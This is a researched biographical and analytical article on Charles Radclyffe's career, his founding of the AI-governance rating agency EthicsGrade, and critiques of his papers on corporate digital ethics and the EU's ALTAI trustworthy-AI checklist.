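# Charles Radclyffe: career in technology and finance, and the founding of EthicsGrade

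## Education and career before EthicsGrade, from published profiles

Charles Radclyffe is a British technology entrepreneur. He led work on artificial intelligence (AI) at the asset manager Fidelity International, then started EthicsGrade, an agency that rated companies on how they govern AI and other digital technology. He now runs EA, a company whose software fills in corporate questionnaires. EA is the trading name of EA Global AI Limited, and the name does not refer to effective altruism.

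Before founding EthicsGrade, Radclyffe ran a consultancy that sold data services to banks, and then assessed new technology for a bank. EthicsGrade rated companies on their conduct with AI, similar to the ratings investors could already buy on how companies treat the environment and their staff.

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the non-financial matters on which investors assess companies, such as carbon emissions and the independence of a board. An ESG rating is a score or grade for how a company handles these matters, and the agencies that produce the ratings usually sell them to investors. Digital ethics covers how an organisation ought to use data, software and AI, beyond what the law requires. For example, the law might allow a bank to let a program decide which customers may speak to a person, but the bank would still have to ask whether doing so is right.

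### Speaker biographies and staff directories

Much of the public information about Radclyffe's career before 2020 comes from conference websites. Speakers usually supply their own biographies for these sites, and organisers may publish them without checking. Several biographies that agree may therefore all rely on Radclyffe's own account.

The wording of the profiles suggests that this is what happened. CogX's *Charles Radclyffe* and CX Network's *Charles Radclyffe*, two biographies from his time at Fidelity International, are nearly identical, and both include the phrase "until recently CEO of NetKernel". AI Summit London's *Charles Radclyffe* is the same text updated by one job, with the phrase now reading "until recently Head of AI at Fidelity International". *If I knew then* (Pipe, 2018), an interview for the news site Bristol24/7, uses the same stock phrases in its introduction.

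Two further sources add useful names and dates, but neither is clearly independent of Radclyffe. The Org's *Charles Radclyffe*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, gives start and end months for most of his posts. It cites no sources, and the dates may well come from a CV that Radclyffe wrote. Floww's *EA seeks to drive enterprise efficiency with its form-filling AI platform* (2024) profiles EA, his present company. EA was using Floww's services to raise money at the time, and Floww added a notice disclaiming responsibility for the information.

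### Education

Radclyffe read law at Cambridge and decided against a legal career, according to London Tech Week's *Charles Radclyffe*. Most of the longer profiles mention the degree but describe it differently. Finextra's trade-press report *Bristol startup NetKernel hires Deutsche Bank innovation lead as CEO* calls it "a degree in law". CogX and another speaker biography, RegHorizon's *Charles Radclyffe*, call it an "MA in Law", and Floww calls it a "master's degree in law".

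Floww's version may mislead because Cambridge confers the Master of Arts "by right" on people who already hold its BA, while most British universities award it by examination. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge MA*, graduates become eligible six years after the end of their first term, and the university does not offer the MA as a postgraduate qualification. Radclyffe therefore most likely took an undergraduate law degree and later received the MA without further study. None of the profiles mentions an LLM, the usual name for a taught master's degree in law.

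Floww also lists a bachelor's degree in business studies from the University of Regensburg, in Germany. No other profile mentions it, including those that list Cambridge. None of the profiles dates either degree. The closest clue is Radclyffe's remark to Pipe that he started a business in 2000, after his gap year, and kept it running at university.

### Three company sales and one failure

That first business repaired computers. Radclyffe was living in Torquay when a friend suggested he advertise. He spent £50 on a notice in the local paper and waited by the phone all day without a call, but found messages on the answerphone when he came home from the pub. He sold the business five years after starting it. He told Pipe he had begun with too little capital and kept such poor accounts that he lost track of cash.

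Most of the biographies credit Radclyffe with three exits, meaning sales of a company, or of a stake in it, by its founders or owners, but do not name the companies. Floww's profile lists them as Titan.co.uk, Smart-Quotes and BIPB. The repair business may be Titan.co.uk, but this is a guess, because Radclyffe did not give Pipe its name. Searches turned up no other information about Titan.co.uk or Smart-Quotes, such as a buyer, date or price, so Floww's profile is the only source found for either sale.

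RegHorizon adds that he "failed at a fourth" company, which he considers the more interesting story. The biography does not name that company either. Radclyffe told Pipe about a round of redundancies, which he blamed largely on his own mistakes, but did not say where it happened.

BIPB is much better documented. It was a London consultancy in business intelligence, which means turning an organisation's data into charts and reports that managers can use. On 2 July 2014 the French consulting group Keyrus announced "a strategic investment" in it. Keyrus (2014) described BIPB as one of the first partners of QlikView, a data analysis product, with offices in London, New York, Paris, Dubai and Johannesburg. Radclyffe, BIPB's chief executive, said in the announcement that the market was short of people who understood data analysis, that BIPB had responded by hiring graduates, and that Keyrus's money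 would let it hire more. In the French text of the announcement, Keyrus (2014) gave BIPB's revenue as about £6 million, said it had more than 40 consultants, and named investment banks among its clients.

Radclyffe was therefore running BIPB when Keyrus bought into it. It is less clear that he "built" the company, and none of the profiles calls him its founder. In the French text, Keyrus dated BIPB's work for clients from 2005, but according to London Tech Week, Radclyffe launched its US operations in 2010 and became chief executive later. Unless he had some earlier part in it, he joined a firm that had been trading for about five years and helped it to grow.

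It is also unclear how much of BIPB, if any, Radclyffe owned when it was sold to Keyrus. He was chief executive at the time, but no published figure exists for his stake. Grant Thornton's *BIPB Limited* (2014), a deal record from BIPB's own advisers, lists a "sale to Keyrus" in June 2014 at an undisclosed price. Keyrus seems not to have bought the whole company at first. In its half-year report two years later, Keyrus (2016) recorded buying the remaining 24.5% from unnamed minority shareholders.

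BIPB dropped its name in April 2016, when Keyrus (2016) announced that the firm would trade as Keyrus UK. Radclyffe had left the firm by then, according to The Org's dates.

### Posts from 2014 to 2020

The Org lists the following roles, some part-time or advisory, between the sale of BIPB and the start of EthicsGrade.

| Organisation | Role, as The Org lists it | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Level39 | Founding member and mentor | January 2014 to June 2017 |
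| Cognicity | Mentor | January to June 2015 |
| Interpretive.io | Angel investor and board adviser | July 2015 to June 2016 |
| Elixirr | Associate Partner | January 2016 to December 2017 |
| Deutsche Bank Labs, London | Head of Emerging Technology | April 2016 to November 2017 |
| University of Bristol | Visiting Fellow | August 2017 to February 2020 |
| NetKernel | Interim CEO | January to June 2018 |
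| Fidelity International | Head of AI | October 2018 to February 2020 |

Level39 is a technology accelerator, an organisation that houses and advises young companies. At Cognicity, Radclyffe coached start-ups working on smart devices and sustainable energy.

London Tech Week and Floww both say Radclyffe held senior roles at the **Royal Bank of Canada**, but neither gives a title or date. The Org's list of his employers omits the bank. According to RegHorizon, he consulted to financial firms between his own ventures, so the work may belong to one of those gaps, possibly before BIPB, though this is conjecture.

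Radclyffe advised on digital and data technologies at Elixirr, which *Chris Bannocks joins partner team of Elixirr* (Consultancy.uk, 2026) describes as a management consultancy. A search found no Elixirr page naming him.

Deutsche Bank Labs was a group of offices where the German bank looked for technology it could use. The first labs opened in Berlin and London in 2015. Deutsche Bank (2016) announced a third in Silicon Valley, and a New York lab followed in March 2017. According to the bank's announcement, reprinted in Markets Media's *DB Opens NYC Innovation Lab* (2017), staff tested products from start-ups and established suppliers and applied the best to problems inside the bank.

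Radclyffe's role was to research and evaluate new technology, particularly AI, automation and high-performance computing. He evaluated more than 200 products in 18 months, according to Financial IT's *Head of Technology at Deutsche Bank Labs Leaves to Drive FinTech Start-Up* (2018), a press release about his departure. In the same release, however, he said he had met "nearly 200 start-ups in the last few years". Based on The Org's dates, he held the post for slightly longer than 18 months.

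Sources differ on his title there. The press release and most of the speaker biographies, including IPE's *Charles Radclyffe* from autumn 2021, give "Head of Technology". The Org gives "Head of Emerging Technology" in both its first entry and its second, *Charles Radclyffe*, which lists him as head of EA. The narrower title fits the work described, which was assessing new products. RegHorizon and The Org place the job in the London labs, while the press release does not limit it to one city. Finextra's headline describes him as the bank's "innovation lead", which probably overstates his role, since Elly Hardwick was the bank's Head of Innovation by March 2017.

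The Org's dates place all of Radclyffe's time at Deutsche Bank within his time at Elixirr. He may have worked at the bank as a consultant while Elixirr employed him. RegHorizon's biography gives this some support, because it moves straight from his consulting for financial firms to the Deutsche Bank job. However, the press release reads more like an announcement of an employee's departure, and no published statement from Elixirr or the bank settles the matter.

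In February 2018 Financial IT and Finextra reported that Radclyffe had become chief executive of NetKernel, a Bristol start-up. The Finextra report closely follows the press release and uses the same quotation from him, so the two reports are not separate confirmations. NetKernel's software spreads large calculations across many computers. It relies on dynamic programming, which stores the answers to parts of a calculation to avoid repeating them. The main intended customers were banks.

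The announcement does not suggest that the appointment was temporary. NetKernel's founder, Peter Rodgers, called Radclyffe "exactly the person we were looking for" and tied the appointment to the company's growth. Floww, CogX and CX Network also call him chief executive, without "interim". But The Org lists him as "Interim CEO" in both entries and gives June as the end of the job. Radclyffe may have taken the post as a permanent one and relabelled it after it proved short, or it may have been temporary from the start and the announcement left this out. Pipe's interview, from late July 2018, is consistent with a departure by June, because Pipe introduced him as a digital ethicist and founder of the Data Philosopher, his blog, and did not mention NetKernel.

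Radclyffe worked at Fidelity International, which manages investments for clients in Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and South America, according to Lee in *Fidelity looks to AI as the future of portfolio management*. London Tech Week says only that he worked at "Fidelity", which could be mistaken for the US firm Fidelity Investments. Fidelity International began in 1969 as the US firm's international arm and later became a separate company, according to WatersTechnology's *Embracing Change*.

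The profiles agree that his title at Fidelity International was "Head of AI". The Org says he focused on AI ethics and innovation, and RegHorizon says he drove the company's AI strategy. A search found no page from Fidelity International that names him. The title is still probably right, because he used it publicly at conferences while he worked there and the company could have objected. The size of the job is unknown, including how many people he managed and whether his team built AI systems or mainly advised on them.

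According to the programme for a CX Network event on 13 November (in 2018 or 2019, going by The Org's dates), Radclyffe prepared a talk on Fidelity International's "digital ethics journey". He proposed to treat AI ethics as separate from risk and safety issues, which he said included bias and "explainability" (whether anyone can explain how a system reached its answer).

Radclyffe held a visiting fellowship at the University of Bristol alongside these jobs. According to London Tech Week and The Org, it began in 2017 and he helped quantum technology researchers commercialise their work. A search found no university page confirming the fellowship. Bristol has invested heavily in this area. Companies that had been through its quantum training centre had raised more than £44.8 million by the end of 2020, according to the university's *Bristol's vibrant ecosystem of vibrant tech start-ups*. It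 is unclear how much Radclyffe contributed.

The sources disagree about when his visiting fellowship ended. The Org gives February 2020, the month he left Fidelity International. IPE still listed him as a visiting fellow in autumn 2021, and a London Tech Week biography that already lists him under EA has him in the post "since 2017". He may have kept the fellowship after leaving Fidelity International, or the organisers may have reused an old biography. The AI Summit London page is an example of such reuse, since its header gives the dates of the June 2024 event but the text beneath still describes Radclyffe as having "recently" left Fidelity International.

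## How Radclyffe explains the turn to digital ethics

Radclyffe traces his interest in digital ethics to his time at BIPB, the data consultancy, and the idea for EthicsGrade to his job at Fidelity International. Most of this account comes from interviews and talks he gave from about 2021 onwards, when he was looking back as much as ten years and had a company to promote.

### The "creepy line"

Radclyffe told the start-up news site TechRound that his data analytics firm's clients saw commercial value in their data, while its engineers enjoyed the technical problem. He came to feel that some of the work was "potentially crossing what I would call a creepy line". Many clients were large financial brands, and he worried that reputations would suffer if people understood how the firm gathered and used data.

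He gave no example of such work, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. By "creepy" he may have meant something lawful that customers would dislike.

Radclyffe dated the worry to 2011, which he called the year Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg became *Time* magazine's Person of the Year. *Time* gave Zuckerberg that title for 2010, so the date is best treated as approximate. In *ACCA Data & AI*, a talk for the accountancy body ACCA, Radclyffe said only that he was running the firm "a decade ago" and grew more concerned as it expanded. London Tech Week names the firm as BIPB and adds that his background in legal philosophy made him consider the wider effects of its technology.

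Radclyffe's interest in digital ethics predates EthicsGrade. In November 2017, about a year before he joined Fidelity International, he gave a TEDx talk on automation. According to Tech Wire Asia's *TEDx androids must control the means of production* (2017), he argued that machines would take most jobs and that people would need new ways to support themselves and find purpose. He wanted incentives to automate essential industries first, such as power, water and food. Robots could, for example, tend mixed crops without the pesticides and fertilisers that single-crop farming needs. An unnamed critic called him a "tech communist".

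Two months later he discussed what the episode notes call "dubious business models exploiting technology" on a podcast (Byford, 2018, *17. Narratives in tech ethics with Charles Radclyffe*). This is closer to the worry he later described at BIPB. Both appearances came years after 2011, and his own account is the only source for the years between. He told TechRound that he regarded the subject as a hobby and never expected it to pay the bills.

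### From Fidelity to ESG

Radclyffe said the hobby became a business idea at Fidelity International. He told TechRound that raising governance and ethics there was "like pushing an open door", because the firm cared about its long-term reputation. He became known for the subject among colleagues, and the investment teams began asking for his view of governance at companies the firm invested in. He concluded that these questions belonged to ESG, although at a very early stage.

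A-Team Insight's *EthicsGrade Measures the ESG Risks of ESG Technology* similarly reports that Radclyffe found nobody was gathering the data needed to answer such questions. He also had a commercial reason. He said on the Georgian Impact Podcast's *Data and Digital Ethics in ESG* in June 2021 that he had "stumbled" across ESG at Fidelity and saw a chance to do some good in an industry that was "fairly broken" and ready for disruption.

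Radclyffe called technology governance an ESG issue because companies would report on it to the market and other outsiders, as they do on carbon targets. Taken literally, this test does not work, because companies also report their revenue and debts to the market, and these are financial matters. The test also leaves out forced labour at a supplier if the company tells nobody about it, though that is still an ESG matter.

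An example from Radclyffe's ACCA talk shows the weakness. A satellite navigation company found that electricity for its data centres was one of its largest operating costs, so it moved route calculation onto its customers' phones, with each phone doing part of the work for the whole network. This cut the company's own costs and emissions, but according to Radclyffe, total emissions rose because a phone is less efficient than a supercomputer.

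Suppose, with invented figures, that calculating a route takes one unit of electricity in a data centre and one and a half units on phones. If the company moved the calculation to phones, it could truthfully report lower emissions from its own operations even though total electricity use had risen by half.

Radclyffe did not name the company or give measurements, so the story is a useful illustration but weak evidence. Whether total emissions would rise also depends on how clean the electricity is in each place. Radclyffe made this point himself, suggesting that engineers in Mumbai might run their computing in Malmö because Sweden's electricity was less polluting than India's.

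His other definitions of ESG fit the example better. On the podcast he described ESG as "all of an organization's non-financial impact", which would include the emissions from customers' phones. In BRINK News' *AI Is an ESG Issue*, he said ESG was about the "non-balance sheet risks and liabilities" that companies, and therefore their investors, face. AI governance can qualify under both the podcast definition, which concerns a company's effects on others, and the BRINK definition, which concerns risks to the company itself. A biased hiring system, for example, harms applicants and may also expose the employer to lawsuits.

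These definitions are broad enough to cover almost any ethical question about a business. Radclyffe came close to saying so when he told BRINK News that businesses dislike the word "ethics" and prefer a synonym such as "sustainability". ESG gave him a vocabulary that investors already accepted and methods he could borrow instead of starting from first principles.

Reporting still matters, because investors can hardly compare companies that disclose nothing. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and Radclyffe expected it to make companies disclose how they managed the quality and risks of their AI systems. These disclosures would make AI governance easier to rate, but AI governance would be an ESG matter even without them.

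Later research gives his argument some support. In *What about investors?*, Minkkinen, Niukkanen and Mäntymäki (2022) found that AI could be material (important enough to affect an investment decision) for various industries, and that including it in ESG analysis may be justified. They also found that investors knew relatively little about AI and had no established practice for assessing its responsible use. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024), which set out a framework developed with investors and 28 companies, still described "a significant gap" in the field.

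Fidelity International later treated AI as a subject for ESG analysis. In *Rise of artificial intelligence underlines role of ESG analysis*, the firm described its work as co-lead of an investor coalition on digital inclusion. The coalition had found that just over 10% of 150 leading AI companies disclosed commitments to ethical AI. This makes Radclyffe's story more plausible, but it does not show what the investment teams were asking while he worked there, or whether he influenced the firm's later view.

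### Ratings fitted to each client's values

Radclyffe wanted EthicsGrade's ratings to reflect what each client cared about. He started by contrasting ESG ratings with credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay. On the Georgian Impact Podcast, he said that credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.61 for ESG ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the agencies' scores rose and fell together exactly. The 0.61 figure matches the average MIT Sloan reported from research on five ESG rating agencies.

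Radclyffe compared an ESG rating to a "pre-baked cake". The agency has chosen the ingredients and the recipe, and an investor who wants a different cake buys several and tries to take them apart. He thought agencies were wrong to deny that their values shaped the scores. He said his own company was no exception, and that anyone who bought EthicsGrade's data at the time was buying "Charles Radclyffe's view of the world". His solution was to let clients apply their own priorities.

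The research behind the 0.61 figure suggests that this would solve only part of the problem. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, divided the disagreement between agencies into three sources:

- **Measurement** (56%): agencies assess the same subject in different ways. For example, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- **Scope** (38%): agencies cover different subjects.
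- **Weight** (6%): agencies give the same subjects different importance.

A client's values most directly affect scope and weight, which together account for 44% of the disagreement. Values may also affect the choice of measure, but much of the remaining disagreement is about how to establish the facts. The researchers also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave the company on particular subjects. Changing the weights for each client would not remove that bias.

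Radclyffe had better support for doubting that the industry should simply agree on one standard. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) also opposed standardising ESG ratings, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate and would discourage research into better ones. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2025), Berg noted that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome, and he expected raters to keep disagreeing.

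Radclyffe's usual example of differing values was facial recognition. In March 2023 he told Grady, in *5 Q's with Charles Radclyffe, CEO of EthicsGrade*, that on an early visit to China he had admired how smoothly the "onboarding process" worked, with smartphone facial recognition and QR codes. He expected the German team to react very differently if he proposed facial recognition to them. He said a single set of global standards would therefore fail.

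He gave BRINK News a hypothetical version about cameras that let staff into an office. He thought nobody in China "would flinch", while Germans would object. Both versions rest on his impression of national attitudes, and he cited no survey.

In the BRINK interview, Radclyffe explained how a company might act on such differences. He said it should ask the people affected, decide, and publish its reasons. It might reject facial recognition as a convenience for office staff but accept it for guarding a factory, where security could outweigh privacy. Engineers could then use five or ten such decisions as a kind of case law, which he thought more useful than a single code of conduct.

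With personalised ratings, the same company may get a high grade under one client's priorities and a low grade under another's, and it could quote whichever suited it. A client who did not mind intrusive surveillance would also receive ratings that overlooked it. Grady raised a related concern, asking whether AI ethics would face the same criticism of greenwashing, which means making a company look more responsible than it is.

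Radclyffe replied that EthicsGrade did not "represent the universal standard of good" and that it aimed to help people see the world through their own priorities. He said that ESG issues involved trade-offs with no right answer, but that an agency could objectively measure how well a company understood its stakeholders (the people it affects, such as staff and customers), took account of their aims, and acted on them.

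This partly answers the concern about comparison, since an agency could put the same questions to every company. It does less to stop ratings from excusing poor conduct. A company whose staff and customers expect little could score well while harming people it does not count as stakeholders. Radclyffe told TechRound that he planned to publish ratings alongside companies' own stated values, which has a similar weakness because modest promises are easy to keep. On the podcast he had dismissed many such statements as marketing, written by senior people who had "agreed on the six or seven least offensive words".

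Radclyffe seemed aware of the gap, because he also told Grady that there had to be some way to encourage companies to go further, especially on transparency. One option would be to use the same evidence about each company for every client and vary only the weights. Clients could then compare companies on any single question. His joke that one "engine" should serve both *The New York Times* and the *New York Post* suggests he had something like this in mind.

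### How the Fidelity story changed

The TechRound interview is undated, but in it Radclyffe mentions the "pingdemic", the wave of self-isolation alerts from Britain's COVID-19 apps in summer 2021. He says there that Fidelity's investment teams had started asking him questions. By March 2023 he was telling Grady that investors "were craving data" on such issues.

The later wording is stronger, and it is hard to reconcile with Minkkinen and colleagues' finding that AI was still relatively unknown to investors. One of EthicsGrade's own analysts also wrote in *AI governance pushes digital risks to ESG forefront* (Buckley) that ESG discussion had so far neglected AI and digital governance. Some teams at Fidelity may well have wanted the data, but demand across the market was probably weaker than "craving" implies.

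The story had changed further by December 2024. Floww wrote that Radclyffe had noticed inefficient ESG data processes at Fidelity, and the administrative burden on companies trying to build a full picture of their sustainability work. According to this account, he then learned from large public companies that requests for information were overloading them, which inspired him to develop EA. The problem had shifted from investors lacking information on technology governance to companies having too many forms to complete, and EA was by then selling software that completes those forms.

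Two company entries on TechRound suggest that Radclyffe's team learned much of this after he left Fidelity. According to *41. EthicsAnswer*, EthicsGrade asked chief sustainability officers how to build the best survey platform, and they replied that surveys were already overwhelming them. The entry places this around the time of a start-up programme EthicsGrade joined in 2022. *15. EthicsGrade*, written in the company's voice, calls EthicsGrade's path "not a linear one" and says the company had struggled to obtain non-public data. Both entries say the original motive was a lack of good data on companies' digital responsibility.

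Radclyffe knew before 2022 that many people saw ESG surveys as a burden. He said so on the Georgian Impact Podcast in June 2021, and counted himself among those who sent them. In The Fintech Times' *Demystifying ESG Reporting* in 2023, before the Floww profile, Buckley also presented the reporting burden as a central problem.

The versions are compatible, because someone at an asset manager could see both that investors lacked data and that companies lacked time. Floww's profile may also compress several years into one story, and it is in Floww's words rather than Radclyffe's. But the emphasis changed with what EthicsGrade was selling, so the 2021 account is the better guide to why he started the company. It is closest to the events and predates the questionnaire business, although he was using it to promote ratings.

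## Papers and other writing, and the co-authors

Radclyffe set out the thinking behind his ratings in *Ethical by Design*, a paper he wrote with Richard Nodell in January 2020. He was still at Fidelity International then, according to The Org's dates. *Ethical by Design* covers how a company might organise its decisions about digital ethics and how to grade its approach. The paper is on SocArXiv, an open archive that publishes social science papers without peer review.

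### Ethics, law and risk

Radclyffe and Nodell distinguished digital ethics from legal compliance and from risk and safety management. Their example is a company that wants software to screen job applicants' CVs. Preventing bias in the software is a risk question, because the company already knows what it wants and has to make the software do it. Whether an algorithm should screen applicants at all is an ethical question. A company could have a lawful, well-tested system and still decide that every applicant deserves to have a person read their CV.

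This distinction is useful because a company can easily treat passing a bias test as the end of its ethical duties. But the line between risk and ethics is harder to draw than the example suggests, because "bias" has several definitions and choosing one is itself an ethical decision.

In a hypothetical case, 100 men and 100 women apply for 30 interviews, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. If the software invites half the qualified people in each group, it picks 20 men and 10 women, so a male applicant is twice as likely as a female applicant to get an interview. If it invites 15 qualified people from each group, men and women have the same chance overall, but a qualified woman is twice as likely to get an interview as a qualified man (75% against 37.5%). Engineers can build either system, but they can't determine by testing which one is fair.

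### Who makes the decisions

If ethics is separate from compliance and risk, someone in the company has to take responsibility for it. Technology firms were already creating such jobs. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd described a recent increase in Silicon Valley companies hiring "ethics owners". In corporate language, "owning" something means being responsible for it, often across several divisions.

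Radclyffe and Nodell described four ways to manage ethics: a board, a council, a group of champions and a network. They compared them on two axes:

- **Expert or inclusive:** whether a few specialists do the work or a wide range of people take part.
- **Low or high strategic integration:** how closely the work connects to the company's main plans.

Specialists know the technology, but they may miss an objection that a junior employee or a customer would raise at once. A group with no connection to strategy may hear about a product only when it is ready to launch, and managers can then ignore its advice. A group that helps set strategy has more influence, but its members may find it harder to oppose a profitable product they helped plan.

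### The maturity assessment

The paper also includes a maturity assessment, which grades how developed a company's procedures are rather than whether its decisions are right. A company scores from zero to five stars on each of seven criteria.

Radclyffe and Nodell gave the example of a Scottish firm whose ethics team is entirely Scottish. The firm scores highly if it sells only in Scotland, but can get at most four stars if it sells across the UK.

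The principle is sensible, but the penalty looks small. Scotland has about 8% of the UK's population, so a firm with customers spread across the country could get four stars with a team that includes nobody from where most of those customers live. Nationality is also a rough guide to how well a team represents people, since an all-Scottish team might be all men in their fifties from Edinburgh. The example also covers only the places where the firm sells. If the firm used software to monitor warehouse staff in Poland, those workers would have at least as strong a claim to be heard as its customers.

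Radclyffe and Nodell presented the assessment as neutral between different values. They said that two firms with opposite policies on gendered chatbots would get the same marks if they had reached those policies through equally mature procedures. For example, one firm might give its chatbot a woman's name and voice, while the other bans this because it reinforces the idea that women are there to serve.

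Chatbots are an easy case, because reasonable people disagree about them and neither policy is likely to do serious harm. A harder case would be if the firms disagreed about selling facial recognition to a government that would use it to track a religious minority. If one firm refused and the other went ahead after months of consultation, a purely procedural assessment could still score them equally. Anyone who took five stars as a sign of acceptable conduct would be badly misled.

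Good procedure makes some bad decisions less likely, because managers hear objections before they act and have to answer them, but it cannot guarantee a good decision. An assessor could add minimum standards, such as refusing to rate any firm that abuses human rights, but the assessment would no longer be neutral.

The scoring was arguably never fully neutral, because giving marks to a team that resembles the firm's customers assumes that customers should have a say in ethical decisions. A firm that left those decisions to trained ethicists on principle could lose marks for acting on its own view of ethics. Radclyffe later accepted that EthicsGrade's ratings reflected his own values, a position that is easier to defend than a claim of neutrality.

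Radclyffe and Nodell predicted that investors and consumers would demand ratings of companies' digital ethics, so their paper can also be read as an early case for EthicsGrade. The prediction was premature at best. Two years later, Minkkinen and colleagues still found no established practice among investors.

### The ALTAI article

Radclyffe's next substantial paper, *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), reviewed ALTAI, a self-assessment tool that a European Commission expert group published in July 2020. He wrote it with Mafalda Ribeiro and Robert Wortham for the peer-reviewed journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. Both co-authors worked at the University of Bath, Ribeiro in the Centre for Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI and Wortham in the Department of Electronic and Electrical Engineering. Wortham had already written about transparency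 in robots.

The article lists Radclyffe's affiliation as the School of Engineering at the University of Bristol. His fellowship there may have continued past the end date given by The Org, or the affiliation may date from an early draft. One passage refers to a consultation that finished "earlier in 2020", which suggests that he and his co-authors wrote at least part of the text that year.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members. In 2019 it proposed that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for AI systems. It then tried out a list of questions with more than 350 stakeholders. According to the group's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the feedback led to a shorter list with clearer wording and a sharper distinction between legal obligations and recommendations.

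A team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork, led by Barry O'Sullivan, turned the list into a website. The user answers questions about an AI system under each requirement, some by choosing an option and some by typing.

| Requirement | Example of what ALTAI asks |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can someone stop the system safely? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Has the organisation tested the system by attacking it? |
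| Privacy and data governance | Can people flag privacy concerns? |
| Transparency | Can the organisation trace which data led to a decision? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does the organisation have a procedure for avoiding unfair bias? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Does the system affect people's work? |
| Accountability | Can an independent third party audit the system? |

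The website then draws a spider diagram, a chart with one arm for each requirement, and recommends improvements. It does not explain how much each answer counts towards the scores, or what it does with typed answers.

### Strengths of ALTAI

Radclyffe and colleagues thought ALTAI's main achievement was to move the debate from principles to procedures. Many organisations had published AI principles but gone no further. ALTAI's questions are about what organisations actually do, and its recommendations help them decide where to start, which the three researchers said they were often asked about at events.

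They also praised ALTAI's breadth. They divided the risks of AI into regulation, safety and ethics, much as Radclyffe and Nodell had in 2020, and matched these to the expert group's lawful, robust and ethical AI. Their example of a purely ethical problem was a social network that traps users in a content bubble. The network might comply with the law and have no statistical bias, yet make money at the expense of its users' mental health or relationships. They thought ALTAI covered nearly all such concerns, although it could have included a question about whether a system harms competition.

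Their claim that ALTAI turns the review of governance into an objective, measurable result is less convincing. The numerical score summarises an organisation's own answers, using weights users cannot see. ALTAI also puts technical and human-centred requirements on the same diagram. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, a 2024 review, found that established metrics often work for technical requirements such as accuracy, but that human-centred requirements need judgement about ethical, legal and cultural factors.

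A 2025 industrial study, *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, shows that a company can receive a low score without learning what to fix. A team with business and technical backgrounds used the ALTAI website to assess an AI system. The system scored lower on human oversight and societal well-being than on the other requirements, but the website recommended no improvements for either. The researchers suggested that known limitations of ALTAI might explain this.

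### Weaknesses of ALTAI

Radclyffe and colleagues objected that ALTAI holds a start-up to the same standard as a multinational, and a company trying out AI for the first time to the same standard as one whose whole business depends on it. They feared that smaller or newer users would get low scores that were "entirely appropriate" for their stage, and would then avoid the tool or keep their results private.

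They also criticised ALTAI for ignoring how dangerous a system is. Software that allocates aeroplane seats needs much less control than software that helps to fly the plane.

These criticisms conflict when a small company builds a dangerous system. A start-up selling flight-control software might deserve leniency because of its size, but passengers need the same protection whoever wrote the software. The article does not settle whether size or risk should matter more. Risk seems the better guide, because a small company's limited resources may explain a low score but do not make its system less likely to hurt people.

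The expert group partly anticipated the problem. It says on its website that organisations may use only the relevant parts of ALTAI, or add to them, to suit their sector. This makes the list more flexible but scores harder to compare, because two companies may have answered different questions.

Radclyffe and colleagues wanted more comparison between organisations because they thought a company would learn most from seeing how it stood against similar ones. They pointed to credit ratings, academic grades and car safety schemes as successful examples. They took the idea partly from ESG practice, along with the habit of first checking whether a risk is material to a particular company or industry.

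Comparing a company with its peers can show it what is achievable, but can also make it look better than it is. If most companies in an industry test their AI badly, one that tests slightly less badly will rank near the top. Comparison works best alongside a fixed minimum standard, such as a set crash test that every car must pass, whatever its rivals do.

Their most urgent criticism concerned the fundamental rights impact assessment, which checks whether a system could breach rights such as privacy, freedom of expression or protection from discrimination. ALTAI advises users to complete this assessment first, but the result does not affect the score, so a system could breach fundamental rights and still produce an impressive diagram.

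They also questioned self-assessment itself, which is cheap and simple but leaves companies to judge their own work. In *Ethical AI Governance*, a review of methods for evaluating trustworthy AI, McCormack and Bendechache described the field as depending mainly on self-assessment, so the weakness is not specific to ALTAI.

Radclyffe and his two colleagues wanted independent auditors and rating schemes to develop alongside EU regulation. Radclyffe was running EthicsGrade, which sold such ratings, when the article appeared, so he stood to gain from this recommendation. The article's main text does not mention the company, and a search found no statement of competing interests. The argument for outside assessment is still sound, and accountants have long accepted it for company finances.

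### Recommendations to governments and companies

Radclyffe and colleagues advised "proto-regulators", public bodies that might later regulate AI, to insist on ALTAI for public-sector AI projects. They wanted the UK government to put its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on a statutory footing, and they wanted the centre to work with European counterparts on a common standard. Their model was the government's move to the web, in which a central team started with quick successes such as online car safety certificates and then oversaw later projects.

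They urged companies to start using ALTAI before the law required something similar, and argued that doing so would protect the companies' reputations whatever their scores. After a failure, a company with a low score could say "we knew it was weak, and we are working to fix it", while one with a high score could say it had done everything reasonably expected of it.

The defence for a low score is weak, because a company that knew its safeguards were poor and released the system anyway may look worse than one that never checked, especially to the people it harmed. It also fits poorly with the three researchers' own concern that low scores would discourage companies from publishing their results.

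Some of the advice was out of date at publication. The article tells companies to send feedback to the expert group so that it can revise ALTAI, but also describes the group as "now disbanded". It discusses the Commission's early thinking on how to classify risk, but not the draft AI Act of April 2021, which set out a classification.

### ALTAI and the AI Act

ALTAI's website was still online in June 2026, but companies in the EU now also have binding rules under the AI Act, passed in 2024. The Act sets obligations according to a system's risk, an approach Radclyffe and colleagues had found missing from ALTAI. The Act's preamble refers to the expert group's seven principles and describes them as non-binding.

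The Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, to carry out the fundamental rights assessment. The Commission's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template for it, so this part of the Act is the nearest thing to a successor to ALTAI. But developers still check their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment. The CV-screening company in *Ethical by Design* would therefore probably buy software that no independent assessor had examined.

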